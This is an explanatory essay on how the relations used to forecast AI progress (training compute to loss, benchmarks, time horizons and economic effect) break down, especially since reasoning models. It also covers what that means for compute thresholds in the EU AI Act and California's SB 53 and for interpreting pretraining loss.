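# When the link between AI measurements and real outcomes changes during a forecast

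## What does it mean for a conversion to change during a forecast?

Forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence mostly rely on proxies. Forecasters can measure the computing power that goes into a model, or its score on a standard test, long before they can see its effect on a firm or an economy, so they estimate the rest from what they can measure. To do this they use a conversion, which is a fitted or assumed relation that turns a measured quantity into an estimate of the outcome they care about. One example is "ten times the training brings ten more points on the test". Another is "a model that can finish day-long programming tasks can do a programmer's job", though people tend to assume this one rather than fit it to data.

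A conversion learned from past models can stop holding before the forecast period ends. A lasting change in the relation is called a structural break, as distinct from a random miss around an unchanged relation. The main recent case began in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model. Developers train reasoning models to write long chains of intermediate reasoning before they answer. They largely use reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model receives rewards for results, often on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

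### The chain from compute to the economy

AI forecasts convert one quantity into another along a chain that runs from training compute to pretraining loss, benchmark score, ability on long tasks, useful work, and economic effect. Few forecasts use every step. Many go from compute directly to long tasks, or from benchmarks to jobs. Skipping steps is still a conversion, but more can go wrong in it.

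Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that it has grown four- to sixfold a year for frontier models since 2010. More compute lowers pretraining loss (also called log-perplexity), which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any later training. The review describes the gains from compute and data as a power law, which means that each tenfold increase cuts loss by roughly the same proportion. But it calls the relation between loss or benchmark scores and general intelligence unclear.

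A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks. Any single one stops being informative once models score near 100%, so the research group Epoch AI estimates one capability score per model from many benchmarks, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Anthropic has its own version, the AECI. As Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, sets out, the ECI rests on the equation

score = σ(α · (C − D))

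where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty, α how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones, and σ an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Epoch has the scores and solves for the rest, so the index is itself the product of a conversion. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind it, found frontier models gaining 0.55 units a year on its original scale and extrapolated to about 4.4 units by October 2028. The paper warned that this method takes no account of what drives the trend.

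Ability on long tasks usually means the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The nonprofit evaluator METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task and fits a curve for the model's chance of success against that length. The horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. A very plain conversion from compute to horizons appears in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025):

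log(time horizon) = constant + β · log(training compute)

The straight line was reasonably accurate over about four orders of magnitude of compute for two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The paper uses these families because the training algorithms stay the same within each while the compute varies. Across the industry, the algorithms change as well.

Missing data also makes it hard to fit the line across frontier models. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, assembled public records for 62 selected AI systems and found only seven with both an estimate of training compute and a METR horizon. Of the 27 closed systems, 19 had no compute estimate, including every closed release from 2026 in the sample.

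The links to useful work and economic effect are looser still. Lewis explains that a test score is linked to what people care about in two steps, from the score to the trait it measures and from that trait to the outcome. Loose links are good enough for ranking. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but nobody would conclude that they are 50% better. A forecast has to estimate how large differences are, as well as which system ranks higher, so it needs far tighter links than a leaderboard does.

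### A variable that had been standing still

Suppose a benchmark score depends on training compute and on inference compute, the computation a trained model uses while answering. Inference compute grows with the length of the model's reasoning and with the number of attempts it makes. Let

score = a + 10·log10(training compute) + 7·log10(inference compute)

and suppose that every model so far has used the same amount of inference compute. Call that amount 1. Its logarithm is 0, so the last term vanishes. With a = −190, models trained on 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP score 50, 60 and 70. A forecaster who has never thought about inference compute fits a line through training compute alone and finds no error whatever.

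The next model is trained with 10^27 FLOP and is forecast to score 80. Its developer also runs it with thirty times as much inference compute, which adds 7 × 1.48, or 10.3 points, so it scores 90.3. The out-of-sample error (the error a fitted relation makes on data that played no part in fitting it) is 10.3 points, even though the relation fitted the old data perfectly. To gain as much from training alone, the developer would have needed about eleven times the training compute. At growth of four- to sixfold a year, that increase would take roughly 16 to 21 months, so a forecast of when models reach 90 would have been wrong by well over a year.

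The coefficient was 7 all along, but even careful analysis of the old scores could not have revealed it, because a regression cannot estimate the effect of a variable that stayed constant in the data.

Less obviously, a conversion can also break because something stops changing. Suppose inference compute had tripled with every tenfold increase in training compute. The forecaster would have fitted a slope of 10 + 7 × 0.48, or about 13.3 points per tenfold increase, again with no error. Once inference compute levels off, that conversion fails in the other direction, overestimating gains, because each further tenfold increase in training compute adds only 10 points.

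*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits an equation similar to the toy one to METR's time horizons, with one component for base models and another for reasoning. In its fit, the base component passes its inflection point, where growth begins to slow, just after o1-preview came out, and reasoning drives the large gains since. The paper also projected a plateau in the near future. That projection has held up poorly so far, since some capabilities are still growing exponentially in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). With few models to work from, the paper had judged its curves by their in-sample error, which stayed at zero in the toy example right up to the failure.

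### Five explanations for one bad miss

When a new model beats a forecast by 10 points, there are at least five possible causes, and they need different corrections. Two are the classic forms of structural break. A level shift is a one-time jump in the outcome for a given input, and a slope change is a change in how much the outcome increases with each additional unit of input.

| Explanation | What happens in the toy example | Error on later models |
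|---|---|---|
| Random error | The equation holds and this model was lucky | Scatters around zero again |
| Level shift | The constant a rises by 10 | Stays near 10 points |
| Slope change | The coefficient on training compute goes from 10 to 15 | Grows by 5 points per tenfold increase in training |
| New input | Inference compute starts to move | Follows inference compute, up or down |
| Changed instrument | Test-makers swap in easier questions | Shows up in old models too, if someone retests them |

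The new input row is awkward because the full equation, with both training and inference compute, never changed, only the shortened one the forecaster was using, which leaves out inference compute. For anyone with a forecast running, that is still a break. If inference compute jumps once and then stays constant, a plot of score against training compute looks exactly like a level shift.

Random error in this field is larger than it looks on the charts. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The horizon for its predecessor, Opus 4.5, was about five hours. On its own, the new measurement is consistent with anything from almost no progress to a thirteenfold gain. Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the figure literally, but she still concluded that her January forecast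 for software engineering had been much too conservative.

The level and slope of a trend can also be wrong independently. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis with the uncertainty in human completion times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would raise or lower the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. At the doubling time of 131 days that METR (2026) estimated for the period since 2023 in its January revision, a factor of 2.3 is about five months of progress. Such an error matters much more for predicting when horizons will reach a particular threshold than for estimating how fast they grow.

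*TasteVal* (2026) may be a recent example of a slope change. It compares the research taste of AI systems, meaning their judgement about experiments, with that of human experts. One of its measures, the compute multiplier, used to double with every 15.7 points of ECI, the general index. The analysis most often places a break in December 2025, and since the break the multiplier has doubled with every 4.6 points (95% interval 3.1 to 8.8). If this holds up, the same gain in ECI now brings over three times as many doublings.

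But a bend in a fixed curve can look like a change in slope. METR's method assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time a human needs. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found the curve nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If models improved at a perfectly steady rate, their horizons would grow faster across the flat stretch and then more slowly after it. A forecaster who had assumed a straight line would wrongly infer two breaks, one at each end of the flat stretch.

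Costa writes a benchmark result as a function of the model, the test version, the prompting or agent setup, the inference budget and the scoring procedure, plus noise. If an evaluator raises the inference budget for a test while customers go on using the model as before, the instrument has changed, and the score rises without any increase in useful work. If customers get the longer reasoning too, the extra compute is a new input, and useful work also increases.

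METR's own series shows how much the instrument can do by itself. In January 2026 it enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228, fixed or removed faulty ones, and moved to different testing software. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 dropped by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The models had not changed. Costa checked how the old horizons map onto the new with a simple linking equation,

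log(new horizon) = α + β · log(old horizon)

in which β = 1 would mean that the revision had merely moved every model up or down by the same factor. On the seven models Costa compared, β was 1.21 (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39), so a doubling on the old suite became a 2.3-fold increase on the new one. Seven models make a thin bridge, but the estimate points to a changed instrument imitating a slope change. In March METR (2026) described a smaller case, in which correcting a statistical mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. Lewis suspects that part of the apparent speed-up of 2024 is an artefact of this sort.

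### What Lucas and Goodhart had in mind

Economists met the problem fifty years ago. Their models of the time contained a fitted trade-off between inflation and unemployment, and governments had begun to treat it as a menu. Robert Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, showed why it would let them down. In a simplified notation, one of his examples is

output = k · (inflation) − k · π + normal output

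where π is the average inflation rate that people have come to expect. As long as π stays roughly constant, it disappears into the constant term, and an economist looking at the data sees a stable trade-off in which more inflation brings more output. A government that then raises inflation for good raises π as well. The two terms cancel and output stays where it was. Here π does the work that inference compute does in the toy example, with the difference that it moves because people respond to the policy.

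Lucas argued that fitted economic relations contain people's decision rules, which change when policy changes. The resulting errors can be large. He calculated that an investment tax credit that firms expect to come and go, typically off for five years and on for one, could change the amount of capital they want by about 4.5 times the standard estimate. Later users often forget that he also limited the claim. He thought it was of "only occasional significance" for short-term forecasting, and in a footnote he treated technological change as a separate reason for fitted relations to drift.

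Charles Goodhart's law grew out of the failure of one of his own findings, which he recounts in *Whither Now?* (1997). At the Bank of England around 1970, he found a stable relation between broad money, incomes and interest rates. The Bank used the result as one argument for dropping direct controls on lending. Without the controls, banks competed for deposits by offering better interest rates, broad money shot up, and the relation broke down within a couple of years. Critics blamed lax policy, but Goodhart attributes much of it to the change of regime. The equation for narrow money kept working. He noticed that in most developed countries, the relation that broke down worst was nearly always the one for the central bank's preferred indicator. He turned this observation into a law, which he meant as a joke. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the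 original wording: a regularity found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In *What is Goodhart's Law?*, Steele (1999) stresses that such a regularity can be real and still depend on the institutions in force when the data were collected.

Manheim and Garrabrant split Goodhart's law into several mechanisms, two of which match cases already discussed. In one, the goal equals the measure plus x up to some threshold and the measure plus y beyond it, so the level shift appears only when someone pushes the measure into a new range past the threshold. In the other, as in the toy example, a cause of the measure that had been "unobserved or constant" changes, but here someone with an incentive finds that cause and increases it.

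Goodhart's law fits AI benchmarks fairly well. *How to game the METR plot* points out that developers are trying to improve on the kind of tasks METR uses. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), RL has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful. So even without cheating, scores on checkable tasks can rise faster than performance on the rest of the work they are supposed to represent.

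Lucas's argument applies more to policy and to the economic end of the chain. Suppose a government capped training compute and someone used the historical line to predict the effect on capability. That line reflects what laboratories chose to do when they could keep buying more compute. Under a cap, they would presumably put more effort into algorithms and inference, so the old coefficient would give a misleading prediction. A conversion from useful work to economic effect would change in the same way if firms reorganised their work once AI became cheap.

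The arrival of reasoning models fits neither idea well. Laboratories changed their behaviour because a technique had started to work, and the old relation failed for that reason rather than because anyone had tried to exploit it. This case belongs under Lucas's footnote on technological change. METR's revisions of its task suite also fit neither idea, since they changed only the measurement. Lucas's remedy was to model how people respond to known rules, which would not have led a forecaster in 2023 to consider inference compute. The forecaster would have had to ask what all the models in the data had in common, and which of those features a developer could change.

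## Why did training compute stop predicting capability by itself?

Until late 2024, the leading language models shared two features that few people noted. Nearly all of their training compute went into learning to predict text, and the trained models answered almost immediately. While both features held, a forecaster could predict capability from training compute alone with little loss of accuracy.

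### The conversion before reasoning models

The classic version dates from 2020. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish, Henighan and colleagues trained models of many sizes and found that pretraining loss follows a power law in compute:

L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, split optimally between model size and data, and C₀ is a fitted constant. The exponent is small, so ten times the compute cuts loss by only about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much. But the relationship held over many orders of magnitude, which made compute to loss the most dependable conversion in the field. The step from loss to capability was always weaker, because models with equal loss can differ in capability, but bigger training runs kept producing more capable models.

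The law needed a correction within two years. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model and tokens are the words or word fragments it learns from. A developer with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most of any increase on size: with ten times the compute, a model about 5.4 times larger and only 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that both should grow at the same rate, by about 3.2 times each. They fitted

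L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of tokens, and 1.69 a floor that no amount of compute removes.

DeepMind had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. It then used a similar compute budget to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The equation predicts a loss of about 1.99 for Gopher and about 1.94 for Chinchilla. Despite this small difference in loss, Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, compared with 60% for Gopher.

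So even in 2022, compute determined loss only for developers who divided it between model size and training data in a particular way. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the 2020 law's error partly to the earlier experiments' use of the same schedule for lowering the learning rate in every model. Later work has disputed that explanation. If the explanation is right, the 2020 law failed much as the toy example did, because a variable had been held constant.

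Developers no longer follow the 2022 recipe either. Ruiloba Portilla (2026), in *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, finds that model size relative to the Chinchilla optimum has been falling to about 0.58 of its previous value each year, halving roughly every 15 months. Developers train these smaller models on more text than the recipe calls for. They accept a higher loss than they could have reached with the same training compute because a smaller model costs less to run, and by then they had a reason to want a lot of cheap inference.

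### What o1's charts showed

OpenAI's announcement of o1 in September 2024 included two charts of accuracy on the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students. Accuracy rose steadily with the compute spent on RL in one chart and with the compute spent on answering in the other. The old conversion had no term for either input. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds an acceleration in 2024 that roughly coincides with the shift to these inputs.

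Many people misread OpenAI's charts of accuracy against compute. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, explained why in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025). The horizontal axes, which OpenAI left unnumbered, are logarithmic, so a straight line means that each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying compute by the same factor.

Ord later worked out that each axis covers a range of about a hundredfold. Across that range, more inference compute took accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, or 30 points for every tenfold increase:

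accuracy ≈ 20 + 30 · log10(inference compute)

with the starting amount set to 1. Going from 20% to 30% then takes 1.15 extra units of compute. Going from 70% to 80% takes about 54. The line for RL compute was half as steep, rising from about 33% to 66% over the same hundredfold range, so the climb from 20% to 80% would need about 10,000 times as much RL. A chart from OpenAI's launch of o3, the next reasoning model, was consistent with this. Four orders of magnitude of RL compute took accuracy on another version of the AIME from about 26% to 88%.

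A straight line on these charts is weak evidence of how cleverly the model uses its extra compute. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown and colleagues ran ordinary models on the same problem up to thousands of times and counted the best attempt. Ord points out that their results look just as straight between 20% and 80%. He guessed that o1 was doing better than that kind of brute force, but the published data were not enough to show whether he was right.

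The o3 results on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy, were even harder to interpret. The o1 models had scored 25% to 32%, and within months o3 scored 76% to 88%. But the high-compute version of o3 used more than 1,000 times as much inference compute as the low-compute version of o1, and it cost about $3,000 per task, which an untrained person would do for $3. OpenAI had also tuned o3 for the test, and it published no results for the two models at the same cost. Ord estimated that the cost of a given result was falling about fourfold a year, threefold from better algorithms and 1.4-fold from cheaper hardware. A 1,000-fold drop would take five years at that rate, so Ord saw o3's scores as a preview of what o1's budget would buy in 2030.

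That was a sound reading of the chart, but the conversion from compute to calendar time now looks too slow. Ruiloba Portilla estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, has been falling by a median factor of 73 a year. The estimate is shaky, since other ways of averaging the same data give factors from 27 to 32,000. Even at a factor of 27 a year, a thousandfold fall takes about 25 months. The index is a different test from ARC-AGI and prices are only a rough guide to compute, but the gap between two years and five is too large for these differences to explain.

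### The exchange rate between training and inference

If inference compute can stand in for training compute, a forecaster needs to know the rate. In 2023, before reasoning models, Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that a developer could save about tenfold on training by spending ten to a hundred times more on inference. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Ord turned estimates of this kind into a rule of thumb:

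effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

By this rule, increasing inference compute 100-fold raises capability about as much as increasing training compute 25-fold. A model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 27 times as much inference compute to reach the same capability.

Ruiloba Portilla checked the rate against public results, grouping models by training compute and averaging the ten best scores at each level of token use. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed around 1.6 million tokens, and models trained with about 10^25 needed 111,300. The ratio is 14.4, or 1.16 orders of magnitude, but the post gives it as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25. The corrected figure is still inside the range that Villalobos and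 Atkinson gave, but it means that making up for a tenfold cut in training compute takes noticeably fewer extra tokens than the post says.

Using 14.4 times the tokens may take less than 14.4 times the compute, because a smaller model does less arithmetic per token. If the 10^24 models had about a third as many parameters as the 10^25 ones, as the Chinchilla recipe would suggest, 14.4 times the tokens would take only about 4.5 times the compute. The saving can also be small. OpenAI's open models gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b differ ninefold in training compute, but each uses only some of its parameters for any one token, 3.6 billion in the smaller model and 5.1 billion in the larger. With that ratio, 14.4 times the tokens would take about ten times the compute. On this one test, making up for a tenfold cut in training compute could therefore take anywhere from about 4.5 to 14 times the inference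 compute. The comparison also pools models built with different algorithms, which may explain part of the gap.

Training compute and inference compute can replace each other only within limits. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, scores stop rising after a certain number of tokens, and models with more training compute score higher at every token budget. Extra training without extra inference also brings diminishing returns, according to Villalobos and Atkinson. On a chart of training compute against inference compute, the combinations that give equal capability therefore form an L shape, and one kind of compute can replace the other only near the corner.

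The rate also depends heavily on the task, and a single coefficient of 0.7 averages over these differences. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger gpt-oss model gained 5.15 times as much per additional token as the smaller one. On tau2-bench, which tests agents that deal with customers, the smaller model gained more. The larger model's advantage tended to be greater on harder benchmarks. This suggests that, on the tasks forecasters and regulators worry about most, longer reasoning is a poor substitute for training.

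Newer models may be able to use more inference before they stop improving. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) argues that some models benefit from extra inference only up to the largest amount they used per task in training, while others keep improving well beyond it. He calls the second ability compute extrapolation and thinks it is recent and still developing. Ruiloba Portilla's results loosely fit this account. On most of the benchmarks, the number of tokens a model could use before its score levelled off has grown since 2024, while the gain per token shows no clear trend.

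Evaluators usually limit how much inference compute a model may use. The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising this limit changes the measured capability of AI agents, the difficulty of the tasks they can solve, and how fast the frontier seems to move. The score of a model trained with 10^25 FLOP is therefore now a curve over inference compute rather than a single number, and published results often give only one point on it.

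### Better training or longer thinking?

o1 brought in RL and longer reasoning together, so comparing a reasoning model with its predecessor mixes their effects. Ord tried to separate them using public results for Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic's first reasoning model, on the assumption that Anthropic had built it from the version of Sonnet 3.5 released in October 2024.

He plotted the reasoning model's scores against the logarithm of tokens used, drew a trend line, and measured how far below it the older model fell at its answer length. That gap is the part of the gain due to RL. The rest comes from longer answers, up to about 30 times as long.

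| Test | Gain from RL at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Ho and Berg had earlier attributed about half of the gain to RL and half to longer output. They tried to isolate the effect of RL by switching off the reasoning model's hidden thinking. But even then the model wrote about twice as much as the older one, so the half they attributed to RL included some of the benefit of longer output.

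The split matters because a developer pays for RL training once, while longer reasoning adds to the cost of every answer. Ord supposed that RL added something like 1% to the training cost of the first reasoning models, but using thirty times as many tokens makes each answer cost roughly thirty times as much. If most of the gain comes from longer reasoning, a benchmark score achieved that way is a weaker guide to what ordinary users will get at ordinary prices.

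Critics of the analysis argued, with good reason, that RL raises the level at which further thinking stops helping, so the older model could not match the newer model's scores by running for thirty times as long. Ord largely agreed, and answered that most of RL's value comes from unlocking longer reasoning. The disagreement is then mostly about how to divide the credit. When two inputs work only in combination, the share credited to each depends on which one the analyst holds fixed, and more data on the same two models will not change that. A forecaster needs to predict what happens when a developer increases only one input, and Ord's percentages do not provide that prediction.

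Another objection is that comparing two models from one company cannot establish a law. Sonnet 3.7 may have differed from its predecessor in ways unrelated to RL, although Ord notes that any such improvement would make the true effect of RL even smaller. Developers can also have a model reason at length, keep the answers that pass a check, and train the next model on them, so the extra compute per answer may be temporary.

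Ord then made a bolder claim, which shows how fragile these exchange rates are when chained together. If matching a 100-fold increase in pretraining compute takes 1,000 times the inference compute, and RL needs twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, then RL compute would have to grow a millionfold to bring the same benefit. One critic guessed that the exponent relating RL to pretraining was 1.5 to 2 rather than Ord's 3, which would lower the requirement from a millionfold to between 1,000-fold and 10,000-fold.

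A simpler and more robust argument for the claim is based on total training compute. When RL used 1% as much compute as pretraining, multiplying it by ten raised the total by about 9%. Once RL uses as much as pretraining, multiplying it by ten makes the total 5.5 times as large. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4's RL compute already matched its pretraining compute in July 2025. In October 2025 Ord concluded that gains from RL for little extra compute were nearly over, and expected compute to contribute less to progress from then on. The continued growth in METR's November update does not refute this, since Ord's main claim was only about compute's contribution and could still be right if something else made up the difference.

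### More capability from the same compute

Better algorithms are the obvious candidate explanation. Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how much less training compute a developer needs each year to reach the same capability. Ord's five-year estimate for o3 used a factor of three per year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* later estimated the factor at about six.

A sixfold annual gain from algorithms is at least as large as the four- to sixfold annual growth in training compute. Together they would multiply effective compute (actual compute adjusted for better algorithms) by 24 to 36 a year. Algorithms would supply 50% to 56% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. *My picture of the present in AI* gives algorithms a larger share of overall progress, perhaps 60% to 80%. By any of these figures, a conversion based on training compute alone leaves out at least half of the growth.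 For years this omission caused little error, because algorithms improved fairly steadily alongside compute and the fitted slope included their effect.

In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year used under 10^26 operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper and now the company's chief science officer, writes that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capability. According to a LessWrong post (backslashN, 2026, *backslashN's Shortform*), an Anthropic employee confirmed that the compute figure includes reinforcement learning.

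Outsiders estimated that GPT-4, released in March 2023, was trained with around 2 × 10^25 operations. Three years of growth at four- to sixfold a year would bring a frontier model to between 1.3 × 10^27 and 4.3 × 10^27. Models trained with under 10^26 operations used at most a thirteenth of the low end of that range. A forecaster told in 2023 how little compute these models would use would have badly underestimated their capability.

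Kaplan also says that public estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates and replied to backslashN, had guessed 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 models and now thinks several of them were below 10^26. He expects the larger Mythos and Fable models were above it, which the word "most" allows. Such errors affect every fitted relation that uses public estimates. If recent models used less compute than the data sets list, algorithms must have improved faster than those data sets imply, and the sixfold figure may be too low.

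However, efficiency gains look much slower when measured in small experiments. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined each year's published training recipe from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public text collection, and trained models with up to 10^19 FLOP. They credited better data with a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better model recipes with a 3.7-fold gain. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

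Some of the gap must arise because they studied only public pretraining methods and scored the models on fairly easy tests. Scale probably explains some of it too, because many innovations help more as compute grows, and a training run of 10^26 FLOP is ten million times larger than theirs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example in which a method saves 10% of compute at 10^20 FLOP but reduces the compute needed by a factor of four at 10^25.

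This is a problem for any forecast that adds algorithmic progress to compute growth as if the two were independent. Part of the measured sixfold gain may have depended on training runs growing at the same time. If compute growth stopped, the algorithmic rate estimated in earlier years would be too high, even if researchers worked just as well as before. Davidson thinks the effect is small if companies measure progress every few months, because compute changes little in that time, and asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

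### Compute thresholds in law

Forecasters can refit the conversion from training compute to capability when it fails, but legislators have written fixed compute thresholds into law. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk, and places extra duties on its provider. California's SB 53, signed in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for RL and other later training.

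These thresholds made sense when legislators set them. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pretraining made up 90% to 99% of training compute when the EU drafted its act, and more pretraining compute reliably produced a more capable model. Since then, developers have come to rely on RL, synthetic training data and distillation, in which a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. Epoch AI notes that regulatory frameworks often don't count the compute these methods use.

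Using more compute at inference can also raise a model's capability without any more training compute. By Ord's rule of thumb, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference would perform like one trained with about 10^27. Forethought published this example in February 2025 but cautioned that most techniques stop helping long before such a multiple, and the plateaus Ruiloba Portilla reported support this. Still, no threshold on training compute could account for this extra capability, even in principle, because it depends on how someone uses the model after training. Ord considered a lower limit, such as 10^24, for models trained to use long reasoning, though this would make the rule more complicated.

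Algorithmic progress weakens the thresholds even if nobody tries to evade them. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a capability that once took 10^26 operations takes 10^25 about 15 months later. The Anthropic disclosure illustrates the problem in California, where a Claude model trained with under 10^26 operations is below the threshold even if it advanced the frontier. SB 53's duties for individual frontier models would therefore not seem to apply to it, though Anthropic presumably remains covered as a company as long as it has trained at least one model above the threshold. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and probably still covers most of the Claude family.

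Meanwhile, the same thresholds capture more and more models that nobody considers dangerous. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) estimates that such thresholds will capture 103 to 306 models by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes from its own projections that regulators will have to handle large numbers of models or raise the threshold over time. On November 30, 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed federal cutoff of 10^25 FLOPs. He said it was about 100 times below the leading models, which he put at roughly 10^27, and would burden smaller developers (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). In Kaplan's figures, which appeared four days later, the gap between the cutoff and the frontier is less than tenfold for most of the year's Claude models.

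Regulators would thus have to raise the compute threshold to keep the number of regulated models manageable, but lower it to keep covering models with the same capabilities, so a single threshold cannot meet both goals for long.

There is still a reasonable case for using compute thresholds as a first filter. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) recommended using them only to identify models that deserve a closer look. Crossing a threshold would trigger notification and evaluations, and the evaluation results would inform which precautions a developer has to take. They also wanted regulators to update the thresholds and add other measures. Developers know roughly how much compute a training run will use before they start it, so regulators can apply a threshold before there is a model to test. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, more training compute still leads to higher scores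 at every inference budget, so a threshold still points toward the more capable models.

A compute threshold is much harder to defend as a ceiling on what anyone may build than as a filter for deciding which models to evaluate. A ban fails if it misses one model, whereas a filter that misses one leaves regulators without an evaluation they may be able to order later on other grounds. The technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Ruiloba Portilla did the study as a fellow, has proposed an international agreement that would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Anthropic's models may have used up to a hundred times that, so the disclosure does not show that the limit is too high today. If efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, however, that hundredfold gap would close in about two and a half years. It might take longer, since the ban would presumably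 slow research and many of the efficiency gains shrink at smaller scales.

backslashN raises the same worry about a proposal known as Plan A, which would make algorithmic advances public on the assumption that inspectors could monitor every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less compute than its designers thought, smaller clusters matter too, and a hidden project becomes easier. Nesov answers that it depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities take. If Fable 5.0 needed 3 × 10^26 operations and newer methods are three times as efficient, a rival would still need 10^26 to match it.

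The EU's AI Act has a partial remedy for models that its compute threshold misses. The Commission can designate a model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, based on criteria that include benchmark results, and it can change the threshold without new legislation.

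## Does pretraining loss still show how capable a model is?

A forecaster who no longer trusts training compute can instead use pretraining loss, the next link in the chain. Better algorithms and data both lower loss, so it reflects improvements that a count of operations doesn't. Outsiders had almost no loss figures for the leading models until November 22, 2026, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's losses since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He also proposed that developers use such figures to set common limits on their progress. Two weeks later Kaplan replied with Anthropic's losses and several reasons to doubt the proposal.

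The two releases suggest that loss still tracks what pretraining contributes to a model, but misses much of what later training adds. The relation between loss and capability also seems to have changed when reasoning models arrived, and then changed again in the opposite direction in 2026.

### What loss measures

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns a probability to every possible next token. An evaluator looks up the probability of "chocolate", repeats this for each token in the test text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages:

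loss = −(1/n) · Σ ln p(correct token)

A probability of 25% on the right token adds 1.39 to the sum, 50% adds 0.69, and certainty adds nothing. OpenAI runs the test on internal code that it keeps out of training. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) puts GPT-3.5's loss at about 0.99, which corresponds to a typical probability of 37% on the right token. GPT-6.2 Astra's loss of 0.761 corresponds to 47%.

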